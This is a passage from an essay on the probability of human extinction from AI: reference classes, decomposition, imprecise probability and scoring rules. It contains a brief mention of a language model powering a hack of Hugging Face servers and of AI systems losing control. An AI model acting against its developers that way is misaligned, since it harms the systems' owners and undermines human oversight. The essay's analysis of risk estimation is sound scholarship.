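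An expert who calls the risk near zero because AI is "just software" is using the reference class in the bottom row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that answer as much as to Hubinger's, because the record of payroll programs is very weak evidence about a system that can outwit the people running it.

### Asteroids and the missing model

A forecaster without close past cases might still have a good model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fictional example of Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a burglar. Holmes can be this precise because he has worked out that the burglar is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Real forecasters rarely know that much about what they are predicting.

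They allow one exception among extinction risks, asteroid impact, whose probability can be estimated without a past case of human extinction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Researchers can extend that relationship to estimate the frequency of impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

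Even this estimate is incomplete. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the frequency of impacts doesn't show whether humanity would manage to deflect an approaching asteroid, and no data settle that. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it makes sense to ask how dangerous asteroids would be if people did nothing about them, but that the same question about AI has no clear meaning, because people have to build AI, and companies work on making it controllable as an ordinary part of making it useful. This difference makes a single figure harder to interpret for AI than for asteroids. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk, which goes too far, because a forecaster can still give a probability for each of several policies.

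The asteroid method can fail even with plenty of data. titotal tries it on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls closely follow a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack killing at least $x$ people falls as a fixed power of $x$. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The pattern holds over three factors of ten, and the calculation extends it over seven more. If the chance of larger attacks fell very slightly faster than the power law predicts, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

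The slope of the line also changed during the period, with the exponent varying between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of more than ten billion. Extending the line is safer for asteroids because the same physics applies to large and small ones. Nobody knows whether a plot to kill everyone would follow the same pattern as smaller attacks such as car bombings, and the same doubt applies to AI.

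Some forecasters are nevertheless applying something like the asteroid method to AI. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks these might well be evidence about the larger ones. The forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

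Extinction is still far beyond a billion deaths. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, discusses that gap in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to three researchers who had evaluated ten methods for estimating such probabilities. He finds complications in inferring from an event's severity the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. titotal adds that AI has killed far too few people to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present systems, while people are worried about future ones. A rise in mid-sized AI disasters would be a good reason for alarm, but a lack of them would be much weaker evidence of safety.

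Researchers have built quantitative models of part of the problem. Several have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must do about as many calculations as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those in asteroid modelling, and note that the models don't address loss of control. They also read the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament on existential risk, and found that the participants weren't using quantitative models and mostly speculated about how AI might behave, much as anyone else would.

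If the estimates are guesses, irrelevant details should be able to change them. titotal cites an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. AI experts might give steadier answers than these graduates, but a belief based on evidence shouldn't depend that heavily on how the question is asked.

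Trying to be modest doesn't help either. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, being asked for the chance of a huge eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed wrongly treated his ignorance as a reason to avoid an extreme number, and Hinton's dismissal of 1% is open to the same criticism.

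### Forecasting unique events anyway

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, rejects the first premise, that a usable estimate needs close past cases or a trusted model. She worked for Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, and she points out that people already make decisions about risks with hardly any record, such as the use of nuclear weapons. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting the 2024 American election from only the four elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, partly because it makes forecasters ask what would raise the danger, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

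Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and four days later the combined forecast was 34%. It reached 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters had no validated model of Vladimir Putin, yet anyone following the forecast would have been better prepared than someone who read only that headline.

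This is a good reply to a strict version of the premise, though one successful forecast can't show how reliable the method is. The forecasters also had more evidence than anyone has about AI extinction. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, troops were gathering at the border, and new reports arrived daily. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the example because they largely agree that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle. They would put the invasion near Grexit on their scale.

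Hickman also argues that numbers help people find out why they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. AI then enables a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

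The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Write $A$ for the attack and $E$ for extinction. Then

$$P(E) \geq P(A)\,P(E \mid A) = 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000, which is already ten times the one in a million that this person started with. The slip rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible" and "a bit more worried". But correcting it wouldn't bring the two people together. Someone who moved from one in a million to one in 100,000 after the attack would be consistent, and so is the person at 10%. Arithmetic can expose a muddled set of beliefs without showing which of two orderly sets is closer to the truth.

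### Breaking the question into steps

Another reply is that AI extinction would require several things to happen, and there are past cases of some of them. *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, separates risk, where past cases give a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to build one from, a distinction made famous by the economist Frank Knight. It puts existential threats under uncertainty. In a forum discussion collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, two forecasters who call themselves Peter and Josh agree that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of Knight's uncertainty, but they think that "breaking the problem into pieces" still makes it easier to forecast and moves it closer to risk.

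For AI, the steps might be that someone builds superintelligence, people lose control of it, and it then kills everyone. This reply challenges the premises about both past cases and models by using a simple model to replace one event that has no record with several that may have one. Researchers can track how quickly AI systems improve, which gives some evidence about the first step. There is a little evidence about the second. Harford mentions that a language model powered this year's hack of the Hugging Face servers, and such incidents may help show how often AI systems do things their developers didn't want. The third step has no record.

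Errors in the steps also multiply. If a forecaster's figure for each of four steps is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are wrong in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 81. titotal cites a failure from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to about 1.6%. He later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. His most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones. With an 80% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance would have been 26%.

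Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rule out breaking the question into steps to set an upper limit on the risk. A chain of events can't be more probable than any one of its steps, so if good evidence showed that one necessary step had only a 2% chance, the risk of extinction couldn't exceed 2%, however little anyone knew about the other steps. The method can't set a lower limit this way, because the step with no record of past cases could have a probability close to zero. It is therefore more useful to someone arguing that the risk is small than to someone defending 10%, provided that every route to extinction passes through the step shown to be unlikely.

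### Averaging over many classes

Freitas-Groff tries to get around the second premise by using many imperfect reference classes instead of looking for one good one. He cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 argument that predictions based on similar past cases usually beat predictions based on the details of the case at hand, and Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters tend to start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff therefore collects several base rates for superhuman AI to use as a starting point.

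The reference classes give very different estimates. When a much more capable species appears, as humans did, it drives a weighted average of 6.69% of other species to extinction across his measures, with a high of 67%. Inventions that seemed threatening in advance give about 4%. Products with a serious defect, including recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, give 2.29%. His extrapolation from incidents with present AI systems gives about 0.07%, though he warns that it fits the data poorly. Overall, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600, compared with 20% in Narayanan and Kapoor's insurance example.

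Averaging narrows the range, but only to between 0.03% and 4%, because the result depends on which average Freitas-Groff takes. For the two clean records in the table above, 3.8% and 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 1.9%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.2%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the class with the highest rate, and a very low rate has much more influence on the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff also has to choose the weights by intuition. He describes the exercise as rough, and at least one figure must be wrong, because he gives a geometric mean of 0.139% for present AI systems when the highest value in that class is 0.104%.

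Critics of such exercises call them "reference-class tennis", in which each side cites its favourite class and nobody changes their mind. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can see which class a high or low estimate depends on. The people who worry most, for instance, have to rely on what humans did to other animals. This helps explain the disagreement, but it doesn't justify a probability estimate. Averaging across classes works when each is partly right and the errors cancel out, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that these classes are informative about superintelligence.

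They dismiss the comparison with animals rather quickly, though. Many arguments for fearing superintelligent AI are about what any highly capable agent would do to get resources, and humans are the only such agent available to study. Freitas-Groff himself warns that biological causes of extinction may differ from anything an AI would do, and that humans may be a poor guide to how a machine would behave. A reader who thinks the comparison is even slightly relevant has a reason to reject an estimate of one in a billion, but still has no good way to choose between 0.03% and 4%.

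## Whether a degree of belief can be withheld

Many philosophers and economists think that withholding a degree of belief is harder than it sounds, even for a forecaster with no good way to choose between 0.03% and 4%. She still has to decide whether to work on AI, what to tell her students and how much to save for old age, and each decision makes sense at some probabilities of extinction and not at others. If she already acts as though some probability held, refusing to name it only stops other people from examining it.

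### Belief as a price

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey made the classic argument of this kind in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He was answering the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had claimed that most probabilities can't be expressed as numbers. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it, and he thought people bet constantly without noticing. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay home.

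The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined a person's degree of belief in an event, or her probability for it, as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Her prices for an event and its opposite must add up to £1, or a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. Suppose a traveller puts 60% on her train being punctual and 50% on its being late. She will pay 60p for a ticket on the first and 50p for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells her both collects £1.10 and pays out £1, so she loses 10p whether or not the train is late. If she had said 60% and 30%, he could have bought both tickets from her for 90p and collected £1.

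A set of bets like this, which loses whatever happens, is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that follow those rules.

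In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among possible actions meet certain conditions, she chooses as though she were maximising her expected satisfaction using one particular set of probabilities. An observer who knew all her preferences could in principle work out the probability she assigns to human extinction from AI without asking her.

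These results are weaker against a refusal than they look. A Dutch book guarantees a loss for someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bettors can avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, and an expert who has given no probabilities can do the same. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a probability, since an expert who gives 0.0001% to extinction and 99.9999% to survival is as safe from a Dutch book as one who gives 90% and 10%.

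Savage's conditions include completeness, which means that for any two actions, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that she may instead be undecided, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to tell indecision from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, adding £10 to one salary will make her choose that job, but if she is undecided, she will still be undecided after the £10. If a person is undecided about enough choices that depend on AI, no single probability follows from her preferences.

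Everyday behaviour also reveals only a range within which a person's probability lies. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth paying into a pension. Suppose £100 in a pension will buy twice as much at retirement as it would today, and the saver cares only about how much she can buy. Paying in is then worthwhile if she has a better than even chance of living to spend it. Her payment shows that she puts the risk of dying first, from AI or anything else, below 50%, but she would make the same payment if she thought it was 0.001% or 40%. Most decisions narrow a person's probability only this loosely, and people who say that everyone "acts on" a probability tend to forget how many probabilities would lead to the same act.

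### Bets that nobody could collect

De Finetti's method works especially badly for extinction. A ticket that pays £1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to its owner, who wouldn't be alive to collect. Someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for the ticket and sell it at any price, and so would someone who thinks extinction is impossible. The method would therefore assign both of them a degree of belief of zero.

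Reversing the order of payment helps a little. A worried person could take £100 from an unworried one today and promise to repay £200 in ten years if anyone is alive. Ignoring interest, she should expect to gain if she thinks the chance of extinction is above 50%. But an ordinary bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies. If a bank would lend her £100 for ten years and ask for £150 back, she should borrow from the bank instead, however likely she thinks extinction is, and nobody could infer her beliefs from her refusing the bet.

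Savage's method has a similar problem. To separate how likely a person thinks an outcome is from how much she cares about it, the method requires her to compare prizes that are equally good whatever happens, but no prize would be as good if everyone were dead. Without such comparisons, her choices reveal only the product of the two. For example, two researchers might each give up a tenth of their salary to help prevent extinction, one because he thinks it is 10% likely and the other because she thinks it is 1% likely but considers it ten times as bad as he does.

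The problem with bets on extinction doesn't show that people have no beliefs about it. A researcher can say whether AI is more likely to kill everyone this century than she is to draw the only red ball from a bag of 100. She needs no payout to make that comparison, and if she can make it, her answer sets 1% as an upper or lower bound on her probability. The only difficulty is that nobody can use her bets to check whether she means what she says.

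### Knight and Keynes

People who decline to put a probability on AI extinction often have Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in mind, whether or not they mention him. His example of risk in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) is a champagne producer whose bottles sometimes burst. The producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakages as a fixed cost. An entrepreneur deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar product faces uncertainty, because he has no record of similar cases to consult. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty.

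Knight wrote, however, that a businessman forms the best estimate he can and is also likely to estimate how far he can trust it. His work therefore gives little support for having no estimate at all.

Keynes sounds more like the experts who decline to give an estimate. In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, he said that a roulette wheel isn't uncertain in his sense and the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote of these, "We simply do not know." Human extinction from AI is more like war or invention than like roulette.

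But Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave much as they would if they had done a proper calculation. They do this mostly by assuming that the future will resemble the present and by copying one another. He thought these conventions were flimsy and liable to sudden collapse. He agreed with Ramsey that people may well act as if they had probabilities, but thought an observer could learn only about their habits from this, and very little about what they knew.

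People can also plan without starting from a probability. Harford retells a story from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. The company forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but never thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have misled the company, and it would have done better to imagine several futures. But its planners would still have had to decide which futures to spend time on, and they could hardly have done that without some sense of which were more likely.

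### Beliefs as ranges

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, James Joyce and others have developed a position between Ramsey's and Keynes's, called imprecise probability. It represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee on which every member has a precise opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If $P$ is the set, her lower and upper probabilities for an event $X$ are

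$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf_{p\in P}p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup_{p\in P}p(X),$$

which are, in effect, the lowest and highest figures on the committee.

One reason to take this seriously is that people don't always act as if they had a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, so no single probability of blue fits both. Both choices make sense if people treat the chance of blue as anywhere from zero to two thirds and prefer bets whose chances they know, such as red at exactly one third.

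This is evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that everyone who acts has an unstated probability in mind. Later experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than psychologists once thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have also argued that people may suspect a trick, since a stranger who offers a bet on an urn might know something about its contents that they don't.

Joyce argues that a single probability doesn't reflect how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased either way, has never been tossed. A forecaster who has to give one number for each coin's probability of heads will say 50% for both, though she knows a lot about the first coin and nothing about the second. Someone using ranges can say 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second.

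Levi also warned against confusing two reasons for vagueness. A person may have a definite degree of belief that she can't measure accurately, just as someone may be unsure of his weight until he steps on the scales. Or she may have no definite degree of belief. The charge that a refusal only hides a number applies only to the first person, and patient questioning might bring her number out.

Someone who believes the chance of human extinction from AI this century is "between 0.001% and 20%", and won't narrow the range, can compare that chance with others that everyone agrees on.

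| Event | Chance | What she must say about AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a heart from a pack of cards | 25% | Less likely |
| Rolling a six | 16.7% | No verdict |
| Drawing the ace of spades | 1.9% | No verdict |
| Tossing twenty heads in a row | 0.0001% | More likely |

Her range commits her to at least an 80% chance that AI won't kill everyone this century, and it rules out a chance of extinction as low as one in a million. She can't tell a colleague who says 10% that he is exaggerating, or one who says 0.1% that he is complacent, because both figures are inside her range. The range corresponds to between 83,000 and about 1.7 billion expected deaths.

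If she had the same range for an event on which bets could pay out, she would pay up to 1p for a ticket worth £1,000 if the event happened, and she would sell one for £200 or more. Between those prices she could refuse to buy or sell. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her, because every bet she accepts is at least fair at every probability in her range. At 5%, for example, all her bets are fair or better, so they can't add up to a certain loss. The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't require her to settle on one probability.

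Choosing what to do is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction would be a loss of 100. A ban on advanced AI would remove the risk but cause a loss of 5, and a milder restriction would halve the risk but cause a loss of 3. The option with the lowest expected loss depends on the probability of extinction.

| Option | If the risk is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
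| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Restrict | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Levi allowed only options that are best at some probability in the range. This rules out the restriction, because doing nothing is better when the risk is below 6% and a ban is better when it is above 4%. Walley favoured a rule that the philosopher Seamus Bradley describes as more permissive. It rejects an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the range. This rule allows the restriction, which is better than a ban at 1% and better than doing nothing at 10%. Both rules allow either a ban or doing nothing, so a minister would get little help from them. That is a real drawback of such a wide range, though picking 1% or 10% just to get an answer would make the decision arbitrary.

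### Why a range of 0 to 100% is different

It might seem safest to widen the range until it includes everything. The trouble is that a person who starts there may be unable to learn. When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by the same formula:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{extinction})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no extinction})}.$$

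Suppose researchers find a way of controlling AI systems that they would be 100 times less likely to find in a world heading for extinction than in one that isn't. Everyone's odds of extinction then fall by a factor of 100, and the range from 0.001% to 20% becomes roughly 0.00001% to 0.25%. The ratio between the odds at its two ends stays the same, but the upper limit is much lower, which could change what she does.

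If the committee's estimates instead range from 0 to 100%, the good news leaves that range unchanged, and so would terrible news. The member who said 20% still moves to 0.25%, but another moves only from 99.9999% to 99.99%, and a more extreme one starts even closer to certainty and ends at 99.9999%. Members at exactly 0 or 100% don't move at all, and for every probability in between, some member ends up there.

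*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* attributes to Roger White and Aron Vallinder the objection that people who adopt ranges of probabilities out of respect for the evidence can end up ignoring evidence altogether. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Joyce accepts that it can happen, but Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it.

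Walley gave an example with this result in 1996. After $n$ tosses of an untested coin, $k$ of them heads, his range for heads on the next toss runs from

$$\frac{k}{n+2} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+2}{n+2}.$$

Before the first toss the range is 0 to 100%, and after 50 heads in 100 tosses it is 49% to 51%. The range can shrink because Walley leaves out committee members who are so stubborn about the coin's bias that a hundred tosses would hardly move them. He makes that judgment before seeing any tosses. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which the apparent ways to escape inertia bring back the conflict with relying only on evidence.

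This solution is much less useful for extinction. Nobody can observe a series of extinctions and survivals, so $k$ stays at zero and the lower limit never rises. The upper limit falls only if people agree on what counts as an earlier case, which is the reference class problem again. For someone who accepts the 24 general-purpose technologies assumed earlier, Walley's formula would give 0 to 7.7%, whose midpoint is the 3.8% from Laplace's rule. Someone who accepts no class, no model and no other starting assumption stays at 0 to 100%, and it is hard to see what evidence could narrow that range.

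### A lightly held number

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post on his site Astral Codex Ten, that a single probability is the best way to express even a very uncertain opinion. His first reason is that percentages let a speaker distinguish degrees of doubt without inventing a new phrase for each. For example, it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second would need new physics.

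He also denies that a probability should show how much the speaker knows. A speaker would give 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased either way, and for a process she knows nothing about whose two outcomes are labelled at random. He compares this with the word "no", which is a good answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although researchers have studied the first question at length and, as far as he knows, have never studied the second. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

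Alexander grants that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about Mars landings or a president's impeachment, but he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Applied as a general rule, this can produce inconsistent probabilities, which a bookmaker could exploit. If a person knows nothing about whether AI, an engineered virus or a nuclear war will be the first thing to wipe out humanity this century, and gives each a 50% chance, her probabilities add up to 150%. She could instead divide 100% equally among the three causes and survival, which would give AI 25%, but then her answer would depend on how many other disasters she had thought of.

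Alexander's argument doesn't really depend on the 50% figure. He expects most people to object that 50% is far too high, and he replies that they can object only because they know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. This is a strong reply to anyone who won't accept any limit, but a much weaker one to someone who accepts "under 50%" and stops there. Alexander says that if people "land at some specific point" after weighing what they know, naming that point isn't a claim to expertise. Defenders of ranges would agree, and add that people often don't land at one.

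In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with this essay. They object only that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too poorly justified to guide policy, and they allow that this could change in theory, though they don't expect it to. An expert who cites them to justify having no degree of belief therefore goes further than they do.

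They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. They could answer that one can judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But they would still need good evidence about the policy's effects, which uncertainty about AI also makes hard to get.

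They recommend a paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who separate a probability from the confidence behind it. If two advisers both tell a president that something is 30% likely, but with different confidence, she may have reason to act differently on each estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three parts of confidence: how good the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to move as new information arrives. The two coins differ in the last part. By Laplace's rule, a single head raises the untested coin's probability of heads from 50% to 67%, while the well-tested coin's stays at about 50%. It may therefore be worth delaying a decision about the untested coin to see another toss.

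Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction from AI do badly on the first two parts. They don't mention the third, but elsewhere in the essay they argue that little evidence is available that could change anyone's estimate. Judged on the third part alone, the forecasts would look stable, but only because of this lack of evidence.

An expert who dislikes bare percentages could use this separation and say "about 2%, with very little confidence". That would give Alexander the number he demands and warn listeners not to rely on it. It won't help an expert who has no figure in mind. A range suits her better, although its width doesn't show why she is uncertain. She may say 0.001% to 20% because she has seen almost no evidence, or because she has seen a lot of conflicting evidence.

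### Declining a number and declining every limit

titotal asks readers for the population of Tanzania without looking it up. Most people don't know, but they can rule out 20 billion, and they would probably have heard if it were as small as the Vatican. He would be equally unable to give an exact chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year, and he is sure that it is tiny. In both cases it is reasonable to decline a number and unreasonable to decline every limit. titotal warns that extinction risks have no natural bounds like those on a country's population, so the limits may be very far apart. An expert who won't go beyond "between 0.001% and 20%" may be frustrating to interview, but she has a consistent belief, and under the definition used here she hasn't refused.

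Some people who say that nobody knows the probability still set limits on it without noticing. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, says in The Irish Times that forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks a low set of forecasts, which includes a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, is probably closer to the truth than a set that gives a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. The two forecasts are about different events and dates, so her comparison can't be exact. If they were about the same event by the same date, her view would imply that its chance is probably below 15.4%, the midpoint, or below about 3.4% if closeness is measured by ratio. Either limit would be informative without requiring her to choose a single number.

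A person who declines to put any limit on the probability isn't incoherent in de Finetti's sense, because someone who takes no bets can't lose any. She may also have a definite belief and keep it private, since Ramsey's argument doesn't require her to publish it. It is harder to defend the claim that she has no limits even in private. Almost anyone would agree that the chance of AI killing everybody by next Tuesday is below 1%, and that is already an upper limit on an extinction probability. She may reply that her knowledge runs out somewhere between next Tuesday and 2100, which is plausible, but then she has to explain why none of what she knows about next week applies to next year.

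An expert who insists on a range of 0 to 100% for this century can't call AI extinction less likely than a coin landing heads, or say that those who fear it are probably wrong. Many experts who decline to give a number want to say that Hubinger's estimate of 10% is too high, but to do so they need an upper limit below 10% and a reason for believing it.

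## Whether forecasts of extinction can be tested

A forecaster can build a track record only if other people can check her forecasts. Harford recounts that Tetlock noticed many experts were too vague to be held to account, so he made each forecast measurable, set a deadline and waited. Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. If a version of it did work for extinction, experts who give estimates could show that their estimates were useful, and experts who decline would need a reason other than that nobody can check.

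### How scoring works

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against what happened. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

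The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her 70% forecast of rain scores $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$ if it rains and $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$ if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for confident mistakes. If she had said 0% and it rained, her Brier score would be 1, the worst possible, but later forecasts could still improve her average. Her logarithmic score would be minus infinity, and her average would stay there however good her later forecasts were.

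Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the logarithmic score still pushes people towards high estimates of extinction risk. They say a forecaster who has only a range in mind should report the top of it, because the score penalizes underestimating a rare event much more than overestimating it. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say she should report the mean. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets her best expected score by reporting 0.505%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, so the score does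 pull estimates upward, but 0.505% is also her overall probability of extinction.

### Scoring when nobody is left

Suppose Hubinger had said exactly 10%. If people are still alive when his decade ends, his Brier score is 0.01, and someone who said zero gets a perfect 0. If everyone is dead, nobody calculates the scores. The lower forecast therefore scores better whenever scores are calculated, however great the danger was. If a forecaster cares only about those cases, believes the probability of extinction is $q$, and states $p$, her expected penalty is $(1-q)p^2$. This is smallest at $p=0$ whatever she believes, so the scoring rule no longer gives her a reason to be honest.

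If someone forecasts a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, survival would be slight evidence against that forecast. A 10% forecast implies a 90% chance of survival and a forecast of zero implies 100%, so surviving the decade favours zero by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Survival would not falsify the 10% forecast, which is a problem for anyone who shares Khlaaf's view that scientific claims must be falsifiable, though a dry day doesn't falsify a 70% forecast of rain either. Weather forecasters can test their forecasts by pooling hundreds of days, but nobody can pool human extinctions.

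Many forecasts of human extinction from AI also run to 2100, and any government that wants to use them has to decide long before then. A forecaster's record on other questions is available much sooner, but it may not show whether she is good at this one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would take the announcement seriously, because skill at predicting elections is very little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They think the same is true of extinction from AI, since no one has a record of forecasting anything similar.

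### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that even a very long record couldn't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event whose chance is one in a million. They conclude that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

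Call G's floor $\varepsilon$, here 0.01. The two forecasters disagree only about events with a true probability below $\varepsilon$, which is 1% of all events. For one of those, with true probability $p$, G's expected Brier score is worse by $(\varepsilon-p)^2$. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003.$$

The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives about $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants and use $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon^2$.

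Luck affects anyone's score much more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule, so an average over $N$ forecasts typically differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. F's advantage shows only if it is larger than that difference. This requires $N$ to be around $1/\varepsilon^4$, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and $1/\varepsilon^6$, or a trillion, for the Brier score. With the constants and exact variances included, these figures rise to about two billion and two trillion.

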